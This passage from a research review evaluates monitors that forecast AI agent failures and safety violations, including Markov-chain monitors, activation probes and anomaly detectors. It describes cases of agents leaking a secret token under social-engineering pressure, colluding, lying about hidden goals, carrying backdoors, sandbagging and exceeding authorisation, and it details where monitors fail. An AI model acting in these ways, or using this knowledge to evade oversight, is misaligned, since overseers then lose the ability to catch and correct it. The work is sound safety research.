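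Decisive steps are hard to spot because 81 per cent of them only read something, which is close to the 75 per cent share among all steps. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss. When four OpenAI models read the finished runs and marked the first mistake, V didn't fall at 64 of the 95 different steps they chose. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. The four models named the exact decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers, but this slightly understates their accuracy, because the restart method itself found the exact step only 28 per cent of the time in simulations.

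The experiment also shows that the task alone often predicts the result. The agent solved 77 of the 150 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none, so for 70 per cent of the tasks a monitor could have forecast the result without any data from the run. Every task in PrefixGuard's test data also occurs in its training data, and the text of the steps can easily reveal which task the agent is doing. Some of PrefixGuard's success at long horizons may therefore come from learning which tasks are hard. That would help a company whose agent does the same jobs every day, but not when the agent starts a new kind of job. Huang and colleagues haven't measured how well the system works on new tasks or new agents.

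### A Markov chain as a yardstick

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) forecast safety violations with a method simple enough to work through by hand. They focus on harm that builds up over several steps, as when an agent reads customer records, writes a summary and emails it outside the company.

Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. Twelve rules turn these into one of five risk levels. Reading sensitive data puts the run at Mild, and reading passwords or other credentials puts it at Elevated. If the agent has read sensitive data and used a network tool, an action that can't be undone moves the run to Violated, where it stays.

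The researchers ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and collected 357 runs. The probabilities below come from their counts of how often each level followed each other level in 285 of those runs.

| Current level | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
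| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A Markov chain assumes that the next level depends only on the current one. If M is the table written as a matrix, the probability of going from level i to Violated within h steps is the matching entry of M multiplied by itself h times:

P(violation within h steps | level i) = [M^h]_{i, Violated}

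With h = 2, a run at Mild can reach a violation in three ways. The agent can violate at the next step (0.13), stay at Mild and then violate (0.74 × 0.13 = 0.096), or move to Elevated and then violate (0.13 × 0.07 = 0.009). The total probability is about 0.24. From Safe, the probability is 0.32 × 0.13 + 0.14 × 0.07, or about 0.05.

Over five steps, the chain gives a probability of 46 per cent from Mild but only 30 per cent from Critical, even though Critical is the more serious level. This is because the table mixes different kinds of task, and Mild occurs mostly in tasks where the agent goes on to send something. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fit a separate chain to each of four task categories. In research and communication tasks, the five-step probability from Mild is 85 per cent. In system administration and debugging, it is below 5 per cent from any level. The monitor looks up the probability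 for the category and current level, and raises an alarm if that probability exceeds a threshold. The ProbGuard system uses a similar chain to decide when to intervene.

In 72 test runs, the monitor detected 36 of the 38 violating runs (94.7 per cent recall) and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe ones (an 11.8 per cent false-positive rate). Its alarms came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. An LLM judge, Claude Haiku, had a recall of 52.6 per cent and a false-positive rate of 38.2 per cent when it assessed each step separately. When it also had the last three actions as context, its recall was 57.9 per cent and its false-positive rate was 47.1 per cent.

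The run's category explains nearly all of these apparently excellent results. The agent committed a violation in all 100 communication runs, in 80 of 100 data-handling runs and in 6 of the 157 others. A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling run without reading it would catch 180 of 186 violating runs, or 97 per cent, and flag 20 of 171 safe ones, or 12 per cent. It would do about as well as the Markov chain and raise the alarm before the first step. A version of the chain that also used the previous risk level had exactly the same recall and false-positive rate.

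Nearly every test task must also have appeared in training. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran each task about nine times and put a fifth of the runs, rather than a fifth of the tasks, into the test set. For a task with nine runs, the chance that all of them ended up in the test set is less than one in a million.

A more basic problem is that the labelling rules record only that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, not what the email contained. An agent that reads customer records, removes the names and sends the requested summary has done its job properly but can still be labelled Violated. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks. That rate is 100 per cent, which suggests that the monitor is largely predicting whether an agent will send the message it was told to send.

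They also conclude that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised, because the chain reaches Violated with probability 1 from every level. This follows from how they defined the states. The chain never moves to a lower level, and each level below Violated has some chance of leading to a higher one, so the chain must reach Violated if it runs for ever, however small those chances are. The probability of a violation from Critical is 1 − 0.93^n after n steps, which is 44 per cent after 8 steps and over 99.9 per cent after 100. But real agents stop when they finish their tasks. Runs in these experiments lasted 8.3 steps on average, and 171 of the 357 ended without a violation.

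### Warnings of wrongdoing

One approach to forecasting violations is to have a language model reason about what the agent will do. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested seven models on recorded runs of office-style workflows and simulated household tasks. Each model had to predict whether the action the agent had just proposed would break a safety rule, and whether actions up to five steps later would. For several models, recall (the share of violations caught) dropped sharply after the first action, while overall accuracy stayed fairly stable because most actions are safe. The models were shown the first action, which makes judging it easier and closer to detection than to forecasting.

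*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can recognise a harmful plan before anything openly wrong has happened. It contains 1,000 paired runs in academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. GPT-5-mini wrote both runs in each pair for the same task, one with honest intentions and one with a hidden aim. Each run has 5 to 10 steps, and the researchers cut off the dishonest one just before its first openly wrong step. The runs are plans written in plain English, with no tool calls or results.

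In one example, a professor has to make grading in a large course more consistent. The professor drafts a marking guide, has the teaching assistants practise on the same sample papers, and sets up a final review that only the professor or a senior colleague controls. Each of these steps is defensible, but the professor then uses the final review to raise the grades of chosen students. The monitor doesn't see this last part, and only 3 of 15 models predicted it.

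Human annotators averaged an F1 of 0.907 on a sample of the runs. The best models were GPT-5-mini (0.852), Gemma3-27B (0.839) and GPT-5.4 (0.815). Three guardrail models, which are classifiers trained to recognise unsafe requests and replies, scored between 0.18 and 0.26.

Half of the runs are dishonest, so a monitor that labels every run "unethical" has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. Two small models scored exactly that. A monitor with a lower score isn't always worse. The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.455 because it missed 62 per cent of the dishonest runs, but it rarely flagged honest ones. GPT-5-mini's first place is weak evidence that it is the best monitor, since it generated the runs and may find its own way of hiding an aim easier to detect.

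The human score has weaknesses. The researchers removed annotators who scored below 0.3, which raises the average. Agreement between annotators was only moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People also scored lower on complete runs, which included the overt wrongdoing, than on shortened ones (0.76 to 0.86 depending on the field, against 0.87 to 0.93). The extra evidence should have made the task easier, so the comparison between people and models is probably rough.

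The test also may not require much forecasting. The researchers ask the model whether the plan contains anything concerning or potentially unethical, without mentioning what comes next. A model gets no credit for correctly finding nothing wrong so far. The text also reveals some of the intent. The researchers removed phrases such as "under the guise of", but the professor's plan still mentions "apparent transparency" and a check that lets the professor "claim oversight". A real agent's tool calls would rarely include such comments.

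Most models did much worse with shorter prefixes. Gemma3-27B scored between 0.17 and 0.34, depending on the field, when given only the first 40 per cent of the visible steps, and between 0.71 and 0.89 when given all of them. GPT-4o scored higher with the shorter prefixes in every field, which is hard to explain if the later steps contain more evidence. Models usually scored lower when they reasoned before answering, and Qwen3-30B fell from 0.80 to 0.59. When reasoning, they tended to approve each step separately, or to accept a plan because it followed a formal procedure.

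The researchers then calculated how the monitors would perform if only 8 per cent of runs were dishonest. Lacking data on misconduct by agents, they based this figure on the share of malicious requests that people send to chatbots. They considered a monitor useful if it missed at most a quarter of dishonest runs and at least 70 per cent of its alarms were correct. No model they tested met both conditions over all five fields. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31 per cent of the dishonest runs. Gemma3-27B missed only 14 per cent, but about two thirds of its alarms would have been false. A few models met both conditions in single fields, including GPT-5.4 in academia. GPT-5.4 was the most advanced model in the test, and newer ones may do better.

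### Forecasting failure and forecasting wrongdoing

Task failure is easier to forecast partly because it is easier to define. A program can check whether the code passes its tests or the refund is in the database, so researchers can label thousands of runs without reading them. Shen and colleagues showed that researchers can also measure the true probability of failure at a given step and compare a forecast with it. Researchers usually have to infer wrongdoing from a rule or a person's judgement. The rules in SafetyDrift can flag a proper email as a leak, and the annotators of *PreAct-Bench* often disagreed with each other.

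A failing agent also tends to leave signs of trouble. Huang and colleagues had AI reviewers read 500 failed runs. The reviewers found that the agent repeatedly tried repairs that didn't work in 119 runs and stopped with a known problem unsolved in 160. In another 147, there was too little evidence to say what had gone wrong. But an agent that breaks a rule competently may show no such signs, as the professor's plan illustrates.

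A forecaster trained on outcomes can learn to treat misconduct as good. Huang and colleagues found that 21 of 265 successful customer-service runs broke a rule for using tools, as did 19 of 94 failed runs. Rule-breaking was more common among failures, so a warning of failure is also some evidence of rule-breaking. But more than half of the runs that broke a rule counted as successes, so training on outcomes labels them as good.

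Restarts could provide better evidence for forecasts of wrongdoing wherever a program can recognise the act. Järviniemi and colleagues did something similar with Mythos 5's worst run. The method works well for an agent that attacks almost every time, but it can miss rare harm. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 restarts per run for tasks that the agent solved about half the time. If an agent did something harmful in one of every 1,000 restarts, 331 restarts would include no example of it about 72 per cent of the time.

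## Do a model's internal activations reveal more than its actions?

A monitor that reads a model's internal activations can often detect that an agent is about to break a rule, even if none of its earlier actions look wrong. But the signal is usually weak until just before the violation, and a classifier trained on the text the agent has read often predicts violations about as well. Activations have a clear advantage when the text lacks relevant information, such as a goal the model acquired in training.

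### Activations and linear probes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each layer of the network produces a list of several thousand numbers, its activations, from which the model calculates what to write next. A linear probe is a small classifier that turns one such list, h, into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w contains one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. Suppose there were only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1 and b = −1. The sum would be 1.5 and the probability 0.82.

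To train the probe, engineers run recorded steps through the model, save h for each one, and label it 1 if the step is bad and 0 if it is good. They then adjust w and b, but not the model's weights, to reduce the same kind of loss as in PrefixGuard, averaged over the recorded steps. What the probe learns depends on the labels. For example, *Agent MechSuits* (2026), which deals with command-line agents, labels the step just before each harmful one as 1, so the probe learns to warn one step ahead.

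While the agent runs, the model reads its whole history before each new step. The monitor takes the activations of the last token at one layer, calculates p and compares it with the threshold before the model has written anything. If the model reasons first, the monitor can take a second reading at the end of the reasoning. The monitor adds very little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) puts the addition at about a hundred-millionth of the agent's own computation.

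### Ordinary outputs produced in unusual ways

Unlike a linear probe, mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't need examples of bad behaviour, only trusted examples. It looks for outputs that the model produced by an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look normal. Suppose the invoice agent normally approves a payment because the details match the supplier register, but approves one because of a certain phrase on the invoice. The method aims to detect that the reason has changed, even though the action is the same.

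The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its 2022 essay *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay in place. If a robber is about to swap it for a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. In symbols, f(x) is some property of the model's output for input x, and E[f] is its average over trusted inputs. For a new input x*, ARC wants to know how far the normal reasons explain the difference f(x*) − E[f]. An unusual input should not raise an alarm if the model produces its output for the normal reasons.

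ARC had no adequate mathematical definition of such an explanation. Experimenters have mostly used a simpler substitute, which is to check whether the model's internal state is far from its usual values. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is a vector of internal readings, μ is its average over the trusted examples, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and which readings rise and fall together. For example, if two readings each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the distance is 2.1 when both are 2 above average. It rises to 8.9 when one is 2 above and the other 2 below, because the two readings almost never move that far in opposite directions.

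Results have been mixed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models to answer correctly when the prompt named a character like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it named one like Bob. They fitted detectors to easy questions with Alice-like characters and tested them on harder questions with both kinds. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance averaged an ROC area of 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama, detectors averaged at least 0.89 on each arithmetic task but only about 0.5, no better than chance, on judging sentiment and on city populations. None of the detectors worked for every model and task. An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. Many scores fell when the researchers added more names and tested on unfamiliar ones, so the detectors had probably been recognising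 the name.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. When the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, the Mahalanobis distance had a ROC area of 0.94 for a model with two billion weights. When the trigger was a biography that implied the user was a software engineer, the area fell to 0.55. Their own method changes the model's weights slightly many times and records the loss ℓ, which measures how improbable the model finds a given output:

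score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr[ℓ(x), ℓ(z)]

If the model uses the same process for x and z, the two losses should rise and fall together, so a low score suggests an anomaly. This method reached at least 0.98 on both triggers, but it needs far more compute than one distance calculation. Both studies tested single answers, so they give little indication of how well mechanistic anomaly detection would work on agent runs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also notes that researchers still lack good ways to divide a network into separate mechanisms.

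### Catching an agent just before it gives in

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, October 2026) tests how early a probe can predict that an agent will leak a secret under pressure. Two agents share a simulated workplace. One holds a secret, such as an access token for deploying software, and has instructions never to share it. The other asks for it repeatedly, for up to 20 rounds. In one run, the first agent refused for four rounds and wouldn't confirm how the token began. In the next round, the second agent described the request as a standard handoff between AI agents, and the first agent posted the token to the team channel.

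There were six such scenarios, each with a different secret. In control runs, where the second agent never asked for the secret, the first agent never leaked it. The main experiment used Qwen3-32B with its written reasoning switched off. The probe read the model's activations at the last token of its input before each step.

Raghav compared the probe with two monitors that read text. One was Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions, used zero-shot (with no examples to learn from). The other was a logistic regression on TF-IDF word weights, trained on the same labelled steps as the probe but given only the latest message. Leaks tended to come early in a run, so Raghav compared each leaking step only with steps from the same scenario and round.

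On new runs of familiar scenarios, the probe had an area under the ROC curve of 0.98, the text classifier 0.96 and Jev 0.75. The gap between the probe and the classifier was within the margin of error. Most of the probe's lead over Jev therefore came from training on labelled examples, and the activations added little. Jev might also have done better with a more carefully written prompt.

Raghav set the probe's threshold to flag 5 per cent of steps in control runs. At that threshold, the probe caught 31 of the 38 leaking steps (82 per cent), while Jev caught 10 (26 per cent) with a similar share of false alarms. Only 24 per cent of the 129 steps the probe flagged were real leaks, but that is more than ten times the base rate of about 2 per cent. Of the 98 false alarms, 77 were spread over 30 of the 51 runs in which the agent never gave in.

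The warning also came very late. The table shows the probe's area under the ROC curve for four questions about the same runs, in scenarios Raghav left out of the training data.

| Question for the probe | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---:|---:|
| Will this step leak the secret? | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Will the next step leak it? | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Will the agent leak it in this round or the next? | 0.67 | 0.64 |
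| Will the agent ever leak it? | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The probe was close to chance at predicting which Qwen3-32B runs would ever contain a leak. Perhaps the model's answer was not yet determined that early, since much of the signal came from the latest message. The secrets were fixed strings, so a simple filter on outgoing messages would have caught every leak. A probe would be more useful if the agent reworded or encoded the secret, but Raghav did not test this.

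### When text is enough

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a model computes its activations from its input using fixed weights. In principle, then, activations add no information to the full input, though they may make the information much easier to extract. This explains why the text classifier's result was close.

Fayyazi and colleagues found a similar pattern in tasks where one fact, such as a line in a policy, determined whether an action was allowed. Just after the agent read that fact, a probe predicted later violations with a ROC area of 0.58, slightly better than the text monitors. While the agent was writing its plan, a text classifier did better than the probe. At the end of the agent's reasoning, just before the action, the probe reached 0.94, and a language model that read the reasoning did slightly better.

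Gao's argument assumes that the monitor has the entire input and can reproduce the model's calculations. A text monitor usually can't reproduce them, which matters when two models turn the same text into different activations. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied two versions of a model that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one had been trained to pursue it, so the same denial was a lie from that version and true from the other. No monitor could tell them apart from the words alone, but a probe separated them with a ROC area of 0.995, catching 94 per cent of the lies and flagging 3 per cent of the honest denials.

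Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's median area was 0.91. Asking the model if it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" worked about as well. The probe scored only 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The researchers suggest that this model may not have believed it had the goal, so there would have been no lie to detect.

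The same researchers also had agents carry out hidden side tasks during ordinary work. Their best probe had an area under the curve of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent of steps, the best probe caught at least 25 percentage points more of one model's bad steps than the best text monitor did. However, the text monitors saw neither the agent's reasoning nor the instructions that contained the side task, while the activations the probe read depended on those instructions.

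### Access to the weights

A company that rents a closed model can't read its activations, so it has to rely on the developer to run probes and report the results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google has put into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

A company can also have a separate open model read the agent's record and probe that model's activations. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) tested this on six benchmarks. In the paper's example, an agent asked to reconcile an invoice pays the right vendor the right amount, but the user had authorised only a review. A probe on an open model with four billion weights had a macro-F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the best existing guard model. This method works for closed agents, but it classifies text, so the second model's activations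 can't reveal a goal that exists only in the agent's weights.

### New tasks and new models

When Jiao and Anderson left each benchmark out of training in turn, the probe's macro-F1 fell to 0.63, barely above the best guard model's 0.61. Other tests found smaller drops. Fayyazi and colleagues' probe had an area under the ROC curve of 0.81 on kinds of task missing from its training data. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) trained probes on models' judgements about safety, then tested the probes on the same models as they chose actions in unfamiliar scenarios. The areas under the curve were between 0.76 and 0.88, but these figures are for the best layer in each model, so they are probably optimistic.

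Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, partly because averaging over thousands of tokens hides a short harmful passage. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average helped. Sending uncertain cases to a language model also helped. This combination had a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, and it used the language model for only about 8 per cent of inputs.

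More varied training data may be the best remedy. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a set of 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, most of them unlike agent work, and their probes kept improving on the side-task tests as they added data. Each new model needs its own probe, but engineers can train it on the same conversations.

Even a probe that ranks cases well can fail at a fixed threshold. One of Gao's probes had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 but caught none of 38 bad cases at a threshold meant to allow 5 per cent false alarms. Two other monitors had false alarm rates of 19 and 20 per cent at thresholds meant to allow 10 per cent. Gao had planned for at least 40 bad cases and considers the test inconclusive because it was too small.

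### Topic or intention?

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of examples, which may have little to do with what the agent intends. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) examined probes for agents that secretly work together to influence a committee's vote. In earlier tests, every colluding agent had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. They added agents that received the same instructions and refused. A published type of probe couldn't tell these agents from the colluders (ROC area 0.46). A new probe, trained with the refusers as negative examples, separated the two groups perfectly, but its ROC area fell to 0.61 when the instructions were removed from the input.

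An agent's activations seem to contain some information about its decision to collude. When agents with identical instructions chose freely whether to collude, a probe trained on their choices reached an area under the curve of 0.73 with the instructions removed. Probes also detected agents whose goal of colluding came from training rather than instructions, with an area of 0.995. The probe trained on free choices was still a weak monitor, catching 45 per cent of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

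Raghav's probe had a related problem. It mostly detected that a disclosure was coming, whether or not the rules allowed it. When new rules allowed the agent to share the secret, the probe still flagged 35 of 36 disclosures made just after the agent had read the file, compared with 45 of 46 when disclosure was forbidden. At other times, it flagged 33 per cent of permitted disclosures and 61 per cent of forbidden ones.

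Fayyazi and colleagues dealt with this by including the same action as a negative example in tasks where it was authorised. Depending on the model, their probe flagged 84 to 98 per cent of violations and 7 to 14 per cent of authorised actions. This is good evidence that a probe can learn to distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones, but weaker evidence about intention, because the fact that made an action forbidden was also in the text the agent had read.

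## Does acting on a forecast make agents safer?

Acting on a forecast can make an agent safer, but the agent usually completes fewer tasks. The result depends at least as much on how the monitor intervenes as on how accurate the forecast is. In one household test, warning the agent prevented about two thirds of unsafe runs. Stopping the agent prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but also most successful ones. In other tests, acting on forecasts made little difference or made the agent worse at its tasks.

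### Ways to use a forecast

Suppose a monitor forecasts that the invoice agent is about to make a wrong payment. The company can respond in five main ways.

| Response | If the forecast is right | If the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | Someone can find the bad payment later, but nothing prevents it | A reviewer loses a few minutes |
| Warn the agent | The agent may correct itself or carry on | The agent may abandon a sound plan |
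| Ask a person | The person can refuse the payment | The payment waits, and someone who gets many needless requests may start approving them unread |
| Block the action | The payment doesn't go out, and the agent has to try something else | The agent can't take a step it needs |
| Stop the run | The agent can do no further damage in that run | The company loses the task, perhaps half finished |

A monitor can also intervene before the agent chooses an action. In *SafeMCP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) use a language model to forecast the situation a tool call will lead to, and then hide tools that would be dangerous there. In their example, an agent with administrator access uses a tool to disable a firewall and keep its connection open. When that tool is hidden, the agent configures specific ports instead. The researchers argue that this disrupts the work less than blocking an action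 the agent has already chosen. But if the forecast is wrong, the agent has to work without a tool it needs.

### When interrupting does more harm than good

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured how much interrupting agents reduces the number of tasks they complete. They trained a small language model to predict whether an agent would fail, and it reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 on new tasks. When the predicted probability of failure passed 0.6, their system either added a warning to the agent's context or undid the agent's last action and let it try again.

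Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without the monitor, r the share of those that it completes with the monitor, and d the share of its original successes that turn into failures. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervening therefore helps only if

p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot test of 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, the agent Qwen-3-8B had p = 89 per cent, r = 12 per cent and d = 56 per cent. Since p is above the break-even failure rate of 82 per cent, the monitor should help slightly. On all 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 per cent. The estimate of d is rough, because the agent completed only about five of the pilot tasks unaided. Some successes would also have become failures on a second attempt without any intervention.

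Interrupting the agents didn't help when they were already good at a task. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, three agents succeeded 57 to 70 per cent of the time on their own. No form of intervention improved these rates, and one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64 per cent to 38.5 per cent or lower. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately.

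Qwen-3-8B answered 57 per cent of the questions unaided, 51 per cent when the trained monitor interrupted it, and 49 per cent when it was interrupted equally often but at random. A better forecaster would have helped little, since even intervening only in runs known to fail would have added 4 to 8 percentage points across the three agents. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11 points.

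These experiments deal with failure rather than serious harm. A company may accept completing fewer tasks to prevent serious harm, but whether that is worthwhile depends on how many tasks it loses for each harmful run it prevents.

### ProbGuard: warning or stopping the agent

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) measured both quantities in *ProbGuard*. Their monitor uses a Markov chain, as SafetyDrift does, but its states come from yes-or-no facts that an expert selects as relevant to safety. For a household robot that is cooking, the facts might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. The state "yes, no, yes" is unsafe because the stove is on and unattended.

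The researchers ran the agent 30 times on each task and counted how often each state followed each other state. The probability of moving from state i to state j is

P(j | i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

where n_ij is the number of moves from i to j, n_i is the number of moves out of i, and k_i is the number of states that could follow i. Adding 1 prevents a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it never happened in the recorded runs. If the agent left a state 30 times and three states could follow, a move it never made gets a probability of 1/33, or 3 per cent.

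The probability of staying safe from state i is then

s(i) = Σ_j P(j | i) s(j)

with s = 0 in unsafe states and s = 1 in states from which the run can no longer become unsafe. The monitor intervenes when s falls below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes it stricter.

The researchers tested the monitor's warning times on Apollo, driving software that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and uses no language model. For driving, they used the plain frequencies, without adding 1. In seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, the monitor always raised an alarm first. With θ = 0.3, it flagged no safe runs, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.8 seconds, with three scenarios under a second. With θ = 0.7, the longest average warning was 38.7 seconds, but the monitor also flagged every safe run. The results therefore show early warning only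 in some situations, and they don't show whether the car could have used the warning to avoid the violation.

The household tests did measure the effect of intervening. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. In some tests the monitor stopped the run, and in others it re-prompted the agent with the safety rule at risk, the current state and the estimated probability. The agent could then choose a different action or carry on.

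| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs (%) | Completed tasks (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No monitor | | 40.6 | 59.4 |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2 | 49.0 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2 | 20.3 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.1 | 47.7 |

Re-prompting the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent and kept 80 per cent of the completed tasks. Stopping it at the same threshold cut unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent but kept only 18 per cent of the completed tasks.

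The forecasts behind these results were not very accurate. If the stopped runs would otherwise have ended as they did without a monitor, the four stopping thresholds imply an area under the ROC curve of about 0.63. Re-prompting still worked fairly well, probably because an agent that gets a mistaken warning can still finish its task. Some of the benefit may also have come from reminding the agent of the rule, regardless of the forecast. The researchers didn't send the same reminders at random, which would have tested this.

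Compared with re-prompting, stopping at θ = 0.9 prevented another 11.5 unsafe runs per 100 but lost another 37.3 completed tasks. Stopping is therefore better only if preventing one unsafe run is worth more than about three completed tasks. That is easy to justify when an unsafe run could start a kitchen fire, but not when it would only misfile an invoice. Stopping also loses more completed tasks per unsafe run prevented when unsafe runs are rarer. If only 1 per cent of runs were unsafe and the monitor still stopped the same shares of safe and unsafe runs, the company would lose about 87 completed tasks for each unsafe run it prevented.

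### Forecasting with a world model

A world model predicts how an agent's surroundings will change after an action. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to make these predictions in words. The model receives the current screen, recent steps, the safety rules and the proposed action, then describes the action's immediate effect and possible later consequences. In one example, an agent gets a project running by upgrading a computer's main Python installation, which breaks other software that depends on the old version. If the predicted risk is too high, SafePred gives the agent an explanation of the problem and prompts it for a different action and a revised plan.

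Chen and colleagues used SafePred, running on Qwen3-Max, to guard an agent running on GPT-4o. On 100 computer tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark, the share of runs that followed the safety rules rose from 87 to 99 per cent, and the success rate rose from 22 to 35 per cent. On WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages, rule-following rose from 55 to 98 per cent and the success rate from 63 to 98 per cent. SafePred also nearly doubled the tokens used on OS-Harm and tripled the running time.

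SafePred may have improved success because its forecaster was a newer model than the agent it guided. When an eight-billion-parameter model trained on stronger models' forecasts replaced that forecaster, rule-following on OS-Harm still rose to 94 per cent, but success rose only to 23 per cent.

The results also provide little evidence about delayed harm, the main reason for using forecasts. On the 44 tasks with delayed risks, the agent followed the rules in 41 without a guard and in all 44 with SafePred. It also followed them in all 44 when given general safety instructions, but then completed only one of the tasks.

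Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, replace the language model's forecast with a small recurrent network, which cuts the time per check to about 25 milliseconds. Their tests put SafePred's at 7 to 19 seconds. DreamGuard estimates the risk that the proposed action is itself harmful (p_now) and the risk that the run is heading towards harm. It averages the second risk over a recent window (p_recent) and over a longer period that gives older steps less weight (p_long). It then combines them:

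S = 1 − (1 − w₁p_now)(1 − w₂p_long)(1 − w₃p_recent)

where the w's are weights. If the three weighted risks are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, S is about 0.61, so several weak signs can add up to an alarm. DreamGuard blocks the action if p_now passes a strict threshold, and holds it for a more cautious response if S passes another.

In a live test with a GPT-5.1 agent, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 73 per cent and a utility rate of 90 per cent, the best balance among the systems tested. But its thresholds did not suit every setting. DreamGuard flagged 3.7 per cent of safe runs on SafetyDrift's data, which Lin and colleagues used to set the thresholds, and 29.4 per cent on AgentDojo.

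### Forecasts as advice and as a gate

Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model's forecasts. In the advice condition, the agent could request a forecast before acting and could ignore it. In the gate condition, the system automatically checked eligible actions, blocked those it classed as too risky and prompted the agent to revise them. The same model acted as both agent and forecaster in the main tests.

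The digital tasks were office-style workflows with rules about tools and information. Their safety score runs from 0 to 100. For the household tasks, the table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks.

| Agent | Digital: no forecast | Digital: advice | Digital: gate | Household: no forecast | Household: advice | Household: gate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
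| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Giving forecasts more influence did not consistently make agents safer. On digital tasks, advice lowered the safety score for two agents, while the gate raised it for all four. On household tasks, the gate clearly helped only Gemini. The gate also reduced digital task completion from 85.7 to 77.3 for GLM and from 89.8 to 85.2 for GPT-5.6-Terra, but changed it little for the other two agents. It used 6.3 times as many tokens as the unguarded agent on digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on household tasks.

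Some of the household differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a forecast there, yet its result fell by 5.5 points in the advice condition. A change of a few points in either direction is therefore weak evidence that the advice had an effect.

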